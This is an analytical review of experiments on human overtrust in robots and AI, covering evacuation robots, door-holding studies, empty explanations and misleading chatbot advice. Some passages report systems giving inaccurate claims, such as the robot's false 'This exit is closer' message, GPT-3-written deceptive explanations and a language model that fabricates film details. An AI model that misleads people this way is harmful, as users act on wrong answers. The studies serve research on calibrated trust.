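In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether a robot could win back followers after a mistake by apologizing or making a promise. A simulated robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. The experimenters asked them whether the robot had done a good job, then announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

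In the emergency, 71 percent of people followed the robot if it had earlier taken the direct route, compared with 24 percent if it had taken the detour. The other groups all had the detour and then saw a speech bubble above the robot, either when they reached the meeting room or during the emergency. The bubble contained an apology for taking so long, a promise to be a better guide, or (only during the emergency) the words "This exit is closer."

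An apology or promise shown straight after the detour did not significantly increase the share of people who followed the robot. Showing the same messages during the emergency significantly increased it, to about the level of the efficient robot, and the claim about the exit also increased it significantly. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, so people were probably not responding just to something new on the screen.

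The title slightly overstates the case for timing. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = .003), but the late and early apologies did not differ significantly (p = .089). Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time. Seeing the message while making the decision may also help. In later tests that Wagner describes, messages shown too briefly did not work either.

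These comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers excluded anyone who could not remember the robot's message, which reduced 450 usable participants to 319. The reported tests imply that only 25 people remained in the early-promise group, compared with 56 and 58 in the two groups that saw no speech bubble and so had nothing to remember. People who remember a message may also be more willing to act on it, so the messages could look more effective than they would be for everyone.

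None of the messages made the robot a better guide. The claim about the exit was inaccurate, because the two exits were about equally far away, and people accepted it without trying to check. This did no harm, since either exit would do, but a robot with a broken sensor could display the same words. "Trust repair" in this sense means getting people to follow a robot again, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

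### Smoke in a real building

After these results, the researchers expected people to stop following a physical robot too. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of 26 people in a real building. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the study was about emergencies. They followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. It had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher was steering it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed.

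The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and using its white arms as pointers. The robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

Since nobody in the two main groups refused, the researchers tried worse failures on 16 more people. For ten of them, the robot stopped working on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot pointed the other six to a dark room blocked with furniture.

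In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that, across all groups, 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The results by group below combine these totals with the group sizes in Wagner's slides and the partial results in Computerworld. The result for the breakdown groups and the last figure for the dark room come from subtraction.

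| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led them directly to the conference room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down on the way | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room during the emergency | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Robinette's statement in the institute's announcement that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot is therefore true only of the 26 in the main experiment. Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen the robot go wrong, but only half had.

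The main result is striking but rests on small groups. Even if only 79 percent of people would follow a robot after a roundabout trip, all 13 in a group would do so about one time in 20. But 79 percent is still far above the 24 percent in the virtual study, so chance can't explain the difference between the two studies. Because everyone also followed the efficient robot, the experiment could not show that a good record made people more willing to follow.

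These 26 people also may not have made a mistake. The robot led them to a real exit, and the way they had come in was full of smoke. They had a decent reason to follow a machine labelled as an emergency guide rather than walk into smoke, even if it had got lost earlier. The dark room is a much better test of overtrust because people could see that the robot's directions were useless. Only two of the six followed them. The paper's abstract groups these two with the two who stood by the robot, and reports that the majority did not leave safely the way they had entered.

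### Authority, hurry and hidden knowledge

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" for people under time pressure. Some participants mentioned its lit sign when asked why they had followed it, according to a later summary in *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017). But the simulated robot in the study of apologies also carried emergency signs, and three-quarters of people abandoned it after one detour. The sign may matter more on a real robot in a smoky hallway, but the physical experiment did not test the robot without one.

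Time pressure is not a much better explanation. Participants in the virtual experiments had a countdown on the screen, and in the maze experiments the emergency version made people less willing to return to a faulty robot than the bonus version did. The earlier experiment in which people most clearly turned against the robot had an emergency in its story. Press reports therefore misdescribed the earlier experiments when they explained the physical result, as they often did, by saying that people distrusted faulty robots only when there was no emergency. However, a story on a screen may create much less pressure than a real alarm.

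In the announcement, Wagner suggested that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". That belief would have been reasonable here, because a building's emergency robot might well be connected to the fire alarms, and a machine that is bad at finding a meeting room can still have correct information about a fire. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies, since the participants had seen the robot fail at one job and then had to judge it at another. Wagner's suggestion would also explain why fewer people followed the robot to the dark room, because knowing more about the fire would not make a pile of furniture an exit.

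Demand characteristics may also have influenced people's behavior. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told people they were testing the robot's ability to guide someone to a room. A volunteer who had agreed to follow the robot for $10 could reasonably have thought the test was still going on when an alarm went off and the robot pointed the way. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, and also the possibility that people followed the robot out of politeness or because they knew they were in no real danger.

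Wagner's slides offer some support for this. People rated the emergency low for realism, but their answers showed a noticeable change in how confused they felt. They concentrated on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. Someone confused by an alarm during an experiment may look for whatever the experimenters have provided, in this case a large glowing robot with moving arms.

The available results can't separate these explanations. An illuminated arrow on a stand would have been a useful control. If people had followed it just as readily, it would be hard to argue that they saw the robot as an authority or believed it knew something. A more natural explanation would be that people in an unfamiliar building go where an emergency sign points.

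### Why the virtual and physical results differ

The virtual and physical experiments differed in several ways. Participants in the virtual ones were adults recruited online, with an average age of about 32, while most of those in the physical building were college students. In the simulation, the other exit had a conspicuous sign, and 85 percent of the people who didn't follow the robot in the apology study went there. In the physical building, few people noticed the sign, and smoke filled the hallway they had entered through.

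The virtual experiments had demand characteristics of their own, which discouraged people from following the robot. In the maze study, the instructions warned people what happened to those with a bad guide. In the apology study, people had to judge the robot's guidance just before the fire, which may have suggested that the study was about its performance. Refusing to follow the robot also had no social consequences. Booth and colleagues cite a 2011 study by W. A. Bainbridge and others (not the Bainbridge who wrote *Ironies of Automation*) in which people considered a robot more trustworthy when it was physically present than when they saw it on a video display.

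A later virtual experiment suggests that whether people follow a robot depends heavily on the alternatives. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner assigned 480 people to eight versions of an office fire with a 40-second countdown. The robot had earlier led them to a meeting room either directly or in a figure of eight. In the emergency, either one robot led the way or several stationary robots pointed the way. In half the versions, a crowd of simulated people ran in the opposite direction. Neither exit was visible from the start.

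| Robot guidance | Followed, no crowd | Followed, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| One robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Stationary robots point, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the earlier mistake reduced following of the lead robot by 15 percentage points, which could be due to chance with about 60 people in each group. With a crowd, the same mistake reduced it by 33 points. People seem to let a robot's past mistakes deter them mainly when they have another option. If the people in the smoky building overlooked the exit sign, their situation was more like that of the 60 percent.

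The same group later ran a larger physical study, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). They tested 112 people in various conditions, setting off a smoke alarm without warning while a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Overall, 95.28 percent followed the robot. This matches 101 of 106 people, so the calculation apparently leaves out six participants.

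*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition in which a robot led each person to a room and stayed while they read an article for four minutes. When the alarm sounded, the robot turned to the door and gestured for them to follow, and 12 of the 14 people did. The procedure includes alarms but no smoke in the hallway, which makes it less likely that people followed the robot in the 2016 study only to avoid the smoke.

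This confirms that people will readily follow a real robot to an unfamiliar exit, but it does little to show that they will follow one they have just seen fail, because the robot in this condition had led them to the room without trouble. The experiment also had the same main weakness as the earlier one, since participants came for a study involving a robot, received $50 and began by following the robot on the experimenter's instructions.

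No independent study appears to have replicated the 2016 result with a robot that fails first. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls physical experiments difficult and costly, and proposes headsets to get more genuine reactions than an ordinary screen allows. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for physical tests in which confederates ignore the robot. These tests could show whether other people draw followers away from a real robot as strongly as the simulated crowd did.

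### Odd requests

In a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, a robot in a home asked people to do odd things, such as throwing away somebody's private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. Unlike evacuees following a robot, these people had little to gain by complying. Robinette and colleagues report that people carried out the requests even when the robot had made errors. Booth and colleagues add that people were less likely to do things they could not undo.

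This probably doesn't measure trust. A guest who pours juice on a plant may not believe that juice is good for plants, but may be humouring the robot or assume that the experimenters have a spare plant. The guest also loses nothing if the robot is wrong, whereas trust in Lee and See's sense requires the person to be vulnerable. Participants' reluctance to do irreversible damage suggests that they thought about the consequences and went along when those seemed minor.

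### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues avoided the problem of volunteers who expect to follow a robot. They put a robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and people learned of the experiment only afterwards. Signs on the doors told residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier the university had emailed students about thieves who got in that way.

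In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies, wore the branding of a fictional delivery company called Robot Grub, and also said it was making a delivery.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

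People were much more likely to let the robot in when it had an apparent purpose. Of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone, 13 left it outside, so people were not simply obedient. Many said they didn't know what it was for. Three-quarters let in the same robot when it carried a box of cookies. This is the best evidence in these studies that a label can give a robot a kind of authority, though the label came with a stated reason and visible food.

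Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive and poses no risk. But opening a door doesn't show that someone holds this belief. Some groups laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, and one woman admitted she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. People's general trust in autonomous systems correlated with helping at 0.38, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variance in helping.

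People are also very willing to hold doors for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. This isn't a proper comparison group, because the attempts took place in 1999 and at airports rather than dormitories. Still, the result suggests that people may let a robot in out of ordinary courtesy rather than any special trust in machines. A human stranger carrying the same cookies would have been a good control for this.

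In the most quoted result, somebody mentioned in 15 trials that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The comparison with other trials was not quite significant (p = .078), and the interviews may have produced some of the result. Booth and colleagues describe asking people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations", and asking people who had refused why. The first question seems more likely to make someone think of a bomb, possibly for the first time. If people had already thought of a bomb when they were at the door, it is very hard to call their help trust. They may have found it rude to refuse, or assumed, as Booth and colleagues suggest, that security staff would deal with it.

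### Random advice and contradictory memories

People are less likely to follow a robot out of politeness when they are deciding whether to kill someone. In two experiments on simulated drone strikes, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether the figures in unclear images were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. In one of the experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, which is weak evidence against physical presence as the explanation for the 2016 evacuation result.

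This is closer to misplaced trust than opening a door is, because people changed a judgement and not just an action. They had seen the images themselves and gave up answers that were often right. But they were unsure, which is a reason to listen to a second opinion. People also don't expect researchers to supply an adviser no better than a coin toss. And asking for a decision again after a disagreement may suggest that the first one was wrong. Repeating the experiment with an unnamed person giving the same random advice would help show how much of the effect comes from the robot.

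In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants were more likely to go with the robot, and most often explained the disagreement as the person misremembering or overlooking something. That is a fair guess, because people forget things and machines usually keep accurate logs. More surprisingly, many participants who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation, whether the robot explained a lot or a little about itself.

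The study attributes this to overtrust and suggests that people may find it easier to accept what a system recommends. But someone who suspects a malfunction, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of one, should still side with the robot if they think there is a 50 percent chance that a relative has forgotten. To call the choice overtrust, a researcher would need to know how likely people thought each error was and what they expected to happen if they chose wrongly.

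*Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025) examines whether a robot's manner can lead people to rely on it. People took turns with a robot searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. They then took a reasoning test in which the robot recommended an answer to each item before they gave their own. They received no feedback on their own answers or the robot's. A robot's attentiveness during a search is no evidence that it is good at puzzles, so people who relied on its answers for that reason would have poorly calibrated trust. They might also follow its recommendations to return a courtesy. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews as well as the test answers.

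Betting is one way to keep politeness from affecting the measurement. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot trying to put a water bottle in the trash and bet on whether it would succeed. They lost $2 of their payout whenever they bet on the robot and it failed. Each person saw one of eleven versions of a key video before betting again. Participants had no need to be polite to a robot in a video, and they could lose real money by betting on one that was likely to fail, although the 2017 maze study showed that small sums don't always outweigh curiosity.

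*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also makes it easier to judge when reliance is a mistake. People counted medicines for a hospital while deciding whether to let a robot deliver them on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75 percent of its autonomous deliveries, so letting it work alone could be sensible for someone busy counting, even after a failure. In the evacuation studies, by contrast, people usually had one bad experience and one decision to make, and nobody could calculate how much weight that experience deserved.

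A person who works with a robot every day will see it fail more than once, and not always in the same way. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) studies this in the laboratory with 54 people at the University of Melbourne, none of whom had worked with robots before. For 18 of them, the robot repeated one type of failure. For the other 36, it failed in three different ways, with various attempts to repair trust. The repeated-failure group had only six people for each type of failure, so the study could detect only very large differences between the types.

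## Machine explanations that carry no information, 2000 to 2026

Some of the people who followed or helped robots may have done so only out of politeness. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without thinking about whether the rules fit. They reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. People also thought a specialist television set provided better content than a generalist one. Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from Langer's later work.

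Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that people see computers as human. Users know that a computer has no feelings to hurt, so a belief in its feelings can't explain their politeness. But this shows only that people's behaviour doesn't follow from their beliefs. Someone can be polite to a computer out of habit and still read every word on its screen. The photocopier study also didn't show whether people had paid attention to the reason they were given.

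If people bring their social habits to computers, and one of those habits is accepting any reason for a small favour, then an empty reason from a computer should work too. This became a practical question with explainable AI, the field that tries to show users why a program produced its output. In *Transparency* (2017), Weller pointed out that the people who read an explanation are not always the ones it benefits. He worried that a company might use an empty explanation "to soothe users", or choose the most convenient of many true ones. He based the first worry on the photocopier study, quoting its results for small favours and repeating the mistaken claim that the experimenters tried to jump a line.

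Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) also discussed the study's implications in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, but they were sceptical of the alarm about opaque algorithms. They argued that people's own decisions are often opaque, so critics may be holding machines to a standard that humans don't meet. Langer's result fits this argument in one way, since people in her study often accepted a stranger's empty reason, which is a low standard for a machine to meet.

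### A salad for somebody's mother

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of empty explanations from a computer. They recruited 30 Germans with a background in IT and randomly split them into three groups of ten. Each person used a mock phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else, as long as this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

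One group saw no explanations, and a second saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." At mealtimes, the app showed the second group a message that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

The third group's explanations had more content. According to these, the app used the mother's age, weight and height to work out figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and calculated the recommended meal's calories and nutrients from her details. The app also displayed its level of certainty. The researchers had only simulated the recommendations, so these "real" explanations described calculations that the app never made.

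| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the algorithm gave truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

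Eight people felt they understood the data processing after reading text that contained almost no information about it. This pattern looks very much like the one Langer's study found for small favours in 1978.

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were small. For the salad choices, Fisher's exact test gives a *p* of about .09 when empty explanations are compared with none, and about .03 when empty and real explanations are combined. The photocopier data have the same weakness. The evidence on trust ratings is firmer, with a *p* of about .006 for the difference between 2 and 9 people, although that is one item picked from several. It is much less clear that empty and real explanations work equally well, because four salads in each group are compatible with a true difference of about 40 percentage points in either direction.

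The supposedly empty explanation for the salad also carried some information. It included a promise of the best result, and the mother had said she would accept salad if it mattered enough. All four people who chose the salad after reading the explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they had taken in the promise and acted on it. Three others had noticed the promise but put her tastes first. These responses don't fit mindlessness well, and nobody can say that the salad was the wrong choice. A better test would have given all three groups the same promise and varied only the reason.

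Eiband and colleagues' most useful suggestion was to test new kinds of explanation against an empty explanation as well as against none, much as drug trials use a placebo. Researchers usually compare a new explanation only with no explanation, so any benefit could come from the mere presence of some text.

### Reasons that look wrong

In the same year, another experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 photographs a simulated program had labelled as cats or dogs. The program was right 95 percent of the time for some students and 70 percent for others. Some students saw no explanation, while others saw red boxes marking the parts of the picture the program had supposedly used. The boxes marked either sensible parts, such as ears and snouts, or poor ones, such as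 background trees and vague patches of fur.

The students then predicted whether the program would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the poor boxes predicted fewer correct labels and gave lower accuracy estimates than those who had seen no boxes, although the program's actual accuracy was the same. Seeing the sensible boxes did not raise students' predictions or estimates compared with seeing no boxes.

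The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the explanations were meaningless in different ways. Eiband's empty text gave people nothing to object to, while a box around a tree is a visibly bad reason for calling an animal a dog. Folkes found a similar contrast at the photocopier, where a selfish reason did worse than the alternatives. The students could also see for themselves whether each label was right, so they did not need the explanation to judge it. They had to rate how well the boxes explained the label after every picture, which made the boxes hard to ignore, whereas the app users were not asked about the explanations until the end.

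*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes how users reacted to a system that scored the mood of a text and coloured each word by its contribution to the score. Some objected that the word "I" counted as slightly negative. Four of 12 users thought the overall score did not match the colours. They assumed it reflected the balance of positive and negative words, but one strong word could outweigh several mild ones. People seemed to start with a simple guess about how the system worked and to look harder only when something contradicted it. If that is typical, people may accept an empty explanation because nothing in it contradicts their guess.

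The lower estimates may have been sensible, although Nourani and colleagues treat them as errors. The students had to predict results on new photographs, where a program that recognises dogs by the trees behind them could easily fail. In a well-known earlier example, an explanation revealed that a program for classifying wolves relied on snow in the background, and people lost trust in it, which most people would call a success for explanations.

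### Chess lessons

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared empty and useful explanations in a chess task where the useful ones could teach something. People recruited online attempted up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles, based on two standard tactics. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, and another got an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group learned what the move did, for example that it "forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. The program gave no help during the test.

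| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The score is one divided by the square root of the product of the number of moves and the number of seconds. Someone who solved a two-move puzzle without mistakes would score 0.129 by taking 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48.

People did better on the test after useful explanations than after empty ones (p = .024). The difference between useful explanations and none was not significant. Neither satisfaction nor ratings of how well the program explained itself differed significantly between any of the groups, including the two whose test scores differed.

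The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the study as support for the claim that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. The results don't support this, because empty explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanation, as Shymanski and colleagues concede in their discussion. They suggest that the explanations annoyed people by briefly blurring the rest of the screen. They may be right, but the questionnaire also found no difference between useful explanations and none, so it may not be sensitive enough to show that empty and useful explanations are equally satisfying.

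The test results are also weaker than they look. The 208 attempts analyzed came from only 70 people, and the analysis appears to treat each attempt as independent evidence. But a strong player will tend to do well on every attempt, and ignoring this makes *p*-values too small. Shymanski and colleagues also dropped 163 of the original 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Some of those attempts were probably careless, but others may have come from people who tried and learned nothing, which is what the test was meant to detect.

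### Explanations for wrong answers

Satisfaction and trust ratings can't show whether explanations lead people to act on bad advice. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that people may accept an AI's explained answers even when those answers are wrong. Participants in the Bansal study were up to three times as likely to say they mostly ignored the AI when judging the sentiment of a text, an easy task, as when answering questions from a law school admission test.

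Sadeghi and colleagues think studies of explanations disagree because some answers are easier to check than others. People who can easily check an answer have little use for the explanation, or may use it to find errors. People who can't check an answer may judge it by how convincing the explanation is.

In a test of the second case, 162 people predicted strokes, rain in Australia and whether water was safe to drink. They answered first, then saw the prediction of a program that chose at random and was right half the time. Some also saw a plausible justification that an algorithm drew from real data, such as the share of similar patients who were at low risk of a stroke. When the program disagreed with them, the odds that people switched to its answer were about twice as high with a justification (odds ratio 2.18, 95 percent interval 1.04 to 4.56). People shown justifications also reported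 more trust in the program and more confidence in their final answers.

The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. People's own confidence mattered much more. Among people who had no confidence in their first answer, the estimated chance of switching was 71 percent without a justification and 87 percent with one, compared with about 10 and 14 percent among confident people. Some of the justifications were also decent evidence. If 86 percent of similar patients are at low risk, this patient probably is too, even if the program's answer is a guess.

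*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the form of an explanation from its content. In the main analysis, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after feedback from an AI. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model now long out of date.

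A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so the verdict accounted for most of the change. People who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts, but the explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on them.

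For false headlines, explanations that did not logically support the verdict produced belief 0.35 points lower than explanations that did, a difference about as large as the increase from adding a false explanation. If people responded only to the word "because", the logic should have made no difference. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between logical and illogical explanations. There were only 28 deceptive explanations in total, so the comparison for false headlines may rest on about seven of each kind, and a few unusually clumsy ones could have produced the difference. Danry and colleagues also cite Folkes as extending Langer's finding, although her results challenged it.

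### Two studies from 2026

An explanation can also fail to expose an error. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, published by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues in February 2026, reports a 2022 study in which 218 people rated six job applicants after reading each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was 40 percent too low for three of the applicants. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, language skills and other qualifications had affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores were also wrong. One showed an applicant's final grade greatly lowering the score, although the CV showed that the grade was above average.

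Hunsicker and colleagues hoped that people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = .003). The charts made little difference when the scores were right. They made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but had no apparent effect on how much they said they trusted it.

The effect was small, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned test of whether explanations help people notice errors had found nothing. The article gives p < .001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, but its *F* value of 7.40 corresponds to a p of about .007, which is still significant.

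Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may have persuaded people, whatever it contained. The experiment can't show this, because nobody saw an empty chart. The charts also gave specific reasons for a low score, and someone who believed that a grade counted against an applicant would sensibly rate that applicant lower. The experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues has the same problem, since both experiments tested false or misleading content rather than no content.

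Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), investigated why explanations can backfire. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI advised everyone, and 102 people also saw how each feature of the car had influenced the advice. The AI was normally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to its right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate.

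Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have opposing effects. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent followed its wrong advice less often, other things being equal. But they also thought it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the result, and both were associated with following wrong advice more often. This fits the older idea that people shift responsibility to machines.

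The experiment provides much less support for this than the model suggests. Only the explanations were assigned at random, and their correlation with wrong switches was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. The researchers measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. Someone who has just followed an AI 12 times may call it competent to justify doing so, so following the AI could have caused the reported trust rather than the reverse. The protective effect of transparency is especially doubtful, because perceived transparency on its own was associated with slightly more wrong switches. It was associated with fewer only after the model adjusted for trust and responsibility, which were both closely related to it.

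### An AI that was not there

The name "AI" may raise people's expectations even without any explanation or advice. This resembles the placebo effect in medicine, in which a patient improves after an inactive treatment. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested it with 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. The experimenters told them that in one half of the session an AI would adapt the pace of the task to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers, but there was no AI in either half.

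Half the people read that the system was reliable and had improved performance in the past. The others read that it was untested and had made people slower or less accurate and more stressed. Both groups still favoured the AI. People's estimates of their own scores, made before and after the task, averaged about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it.

Their actual performance barely changed. They were right 90.1 percent of the time with the supposed AI and 89.4 percent without it, a gain of between one and two letters in 200, and they responded 7 milliseconds faster. Practice between the two halves made three times as much difference to their speed. Expectations may not have caused the gain, since Kloft and colleagues found it whether or not people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI. Only 27 of the 64 had fully believed in it.

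The more interesting result is that people expected help from a system after reading that it did harm. This looks like overtrust, though they may have skimmed the warning or doubted that researchers would build a system to make people worse. To check for skimming, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The people who had to answer questions no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

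An AI label can also make people less favourable. Kloft and colleagues cite a study in which people rated artworks lower when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. The label's effect probably depends on what the machine is supposed to do, since people may expect a computer to be good at adjusting the pace of a task and bad at painting.

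## Reliance on answers from chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Most of the machines in the earlier experiments did one job, so people could form expectations about how well they would do it. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Someone who has found it reliable on cooking learns little about how it will do on tax law, and the company may replace the model within months.

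The students in Skitka's experiments could also check the aid against gauges that were always correct, but chatbot users often have only the answer on the screen. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots replace the intermediate steps of gathering information with a single response, and that people over-rely on them even when they know the answers are imperfect. Users can look for another source, but that usually takes much longer than reading the answer.

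### Questions chosen to make the AI wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five online experiments, 3,132 people tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could also get advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would probably make something up.

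In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 people, the researchers showed wrong answers saved from the first experiment. There, the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People with access to AI chose whether to see its advice in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically.

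| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but they still did worse than people without AI. Payment also reduced how often they consulted the AI when they could choose, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would lead people to decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect. Payment had no significant effect on declining in Study 2, where the researchers explained the rule only once,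 but it did in Study 3, where they included a reminder with every question. AI did not significantly weaken the effect in any experiment.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. In the unpaid groups, it averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI got only a tenth of the questions right. In the paid groups, the averages were 38 and 74. The statement in the paper's abstract that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the paid groups but understates the difference between the unpaid ones.

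At most a small part of the difference comes from the people who declined, who presumably reported low confidence and were mostly in the group without AI. Even if they all reported zero, unpaid people without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they did answer.

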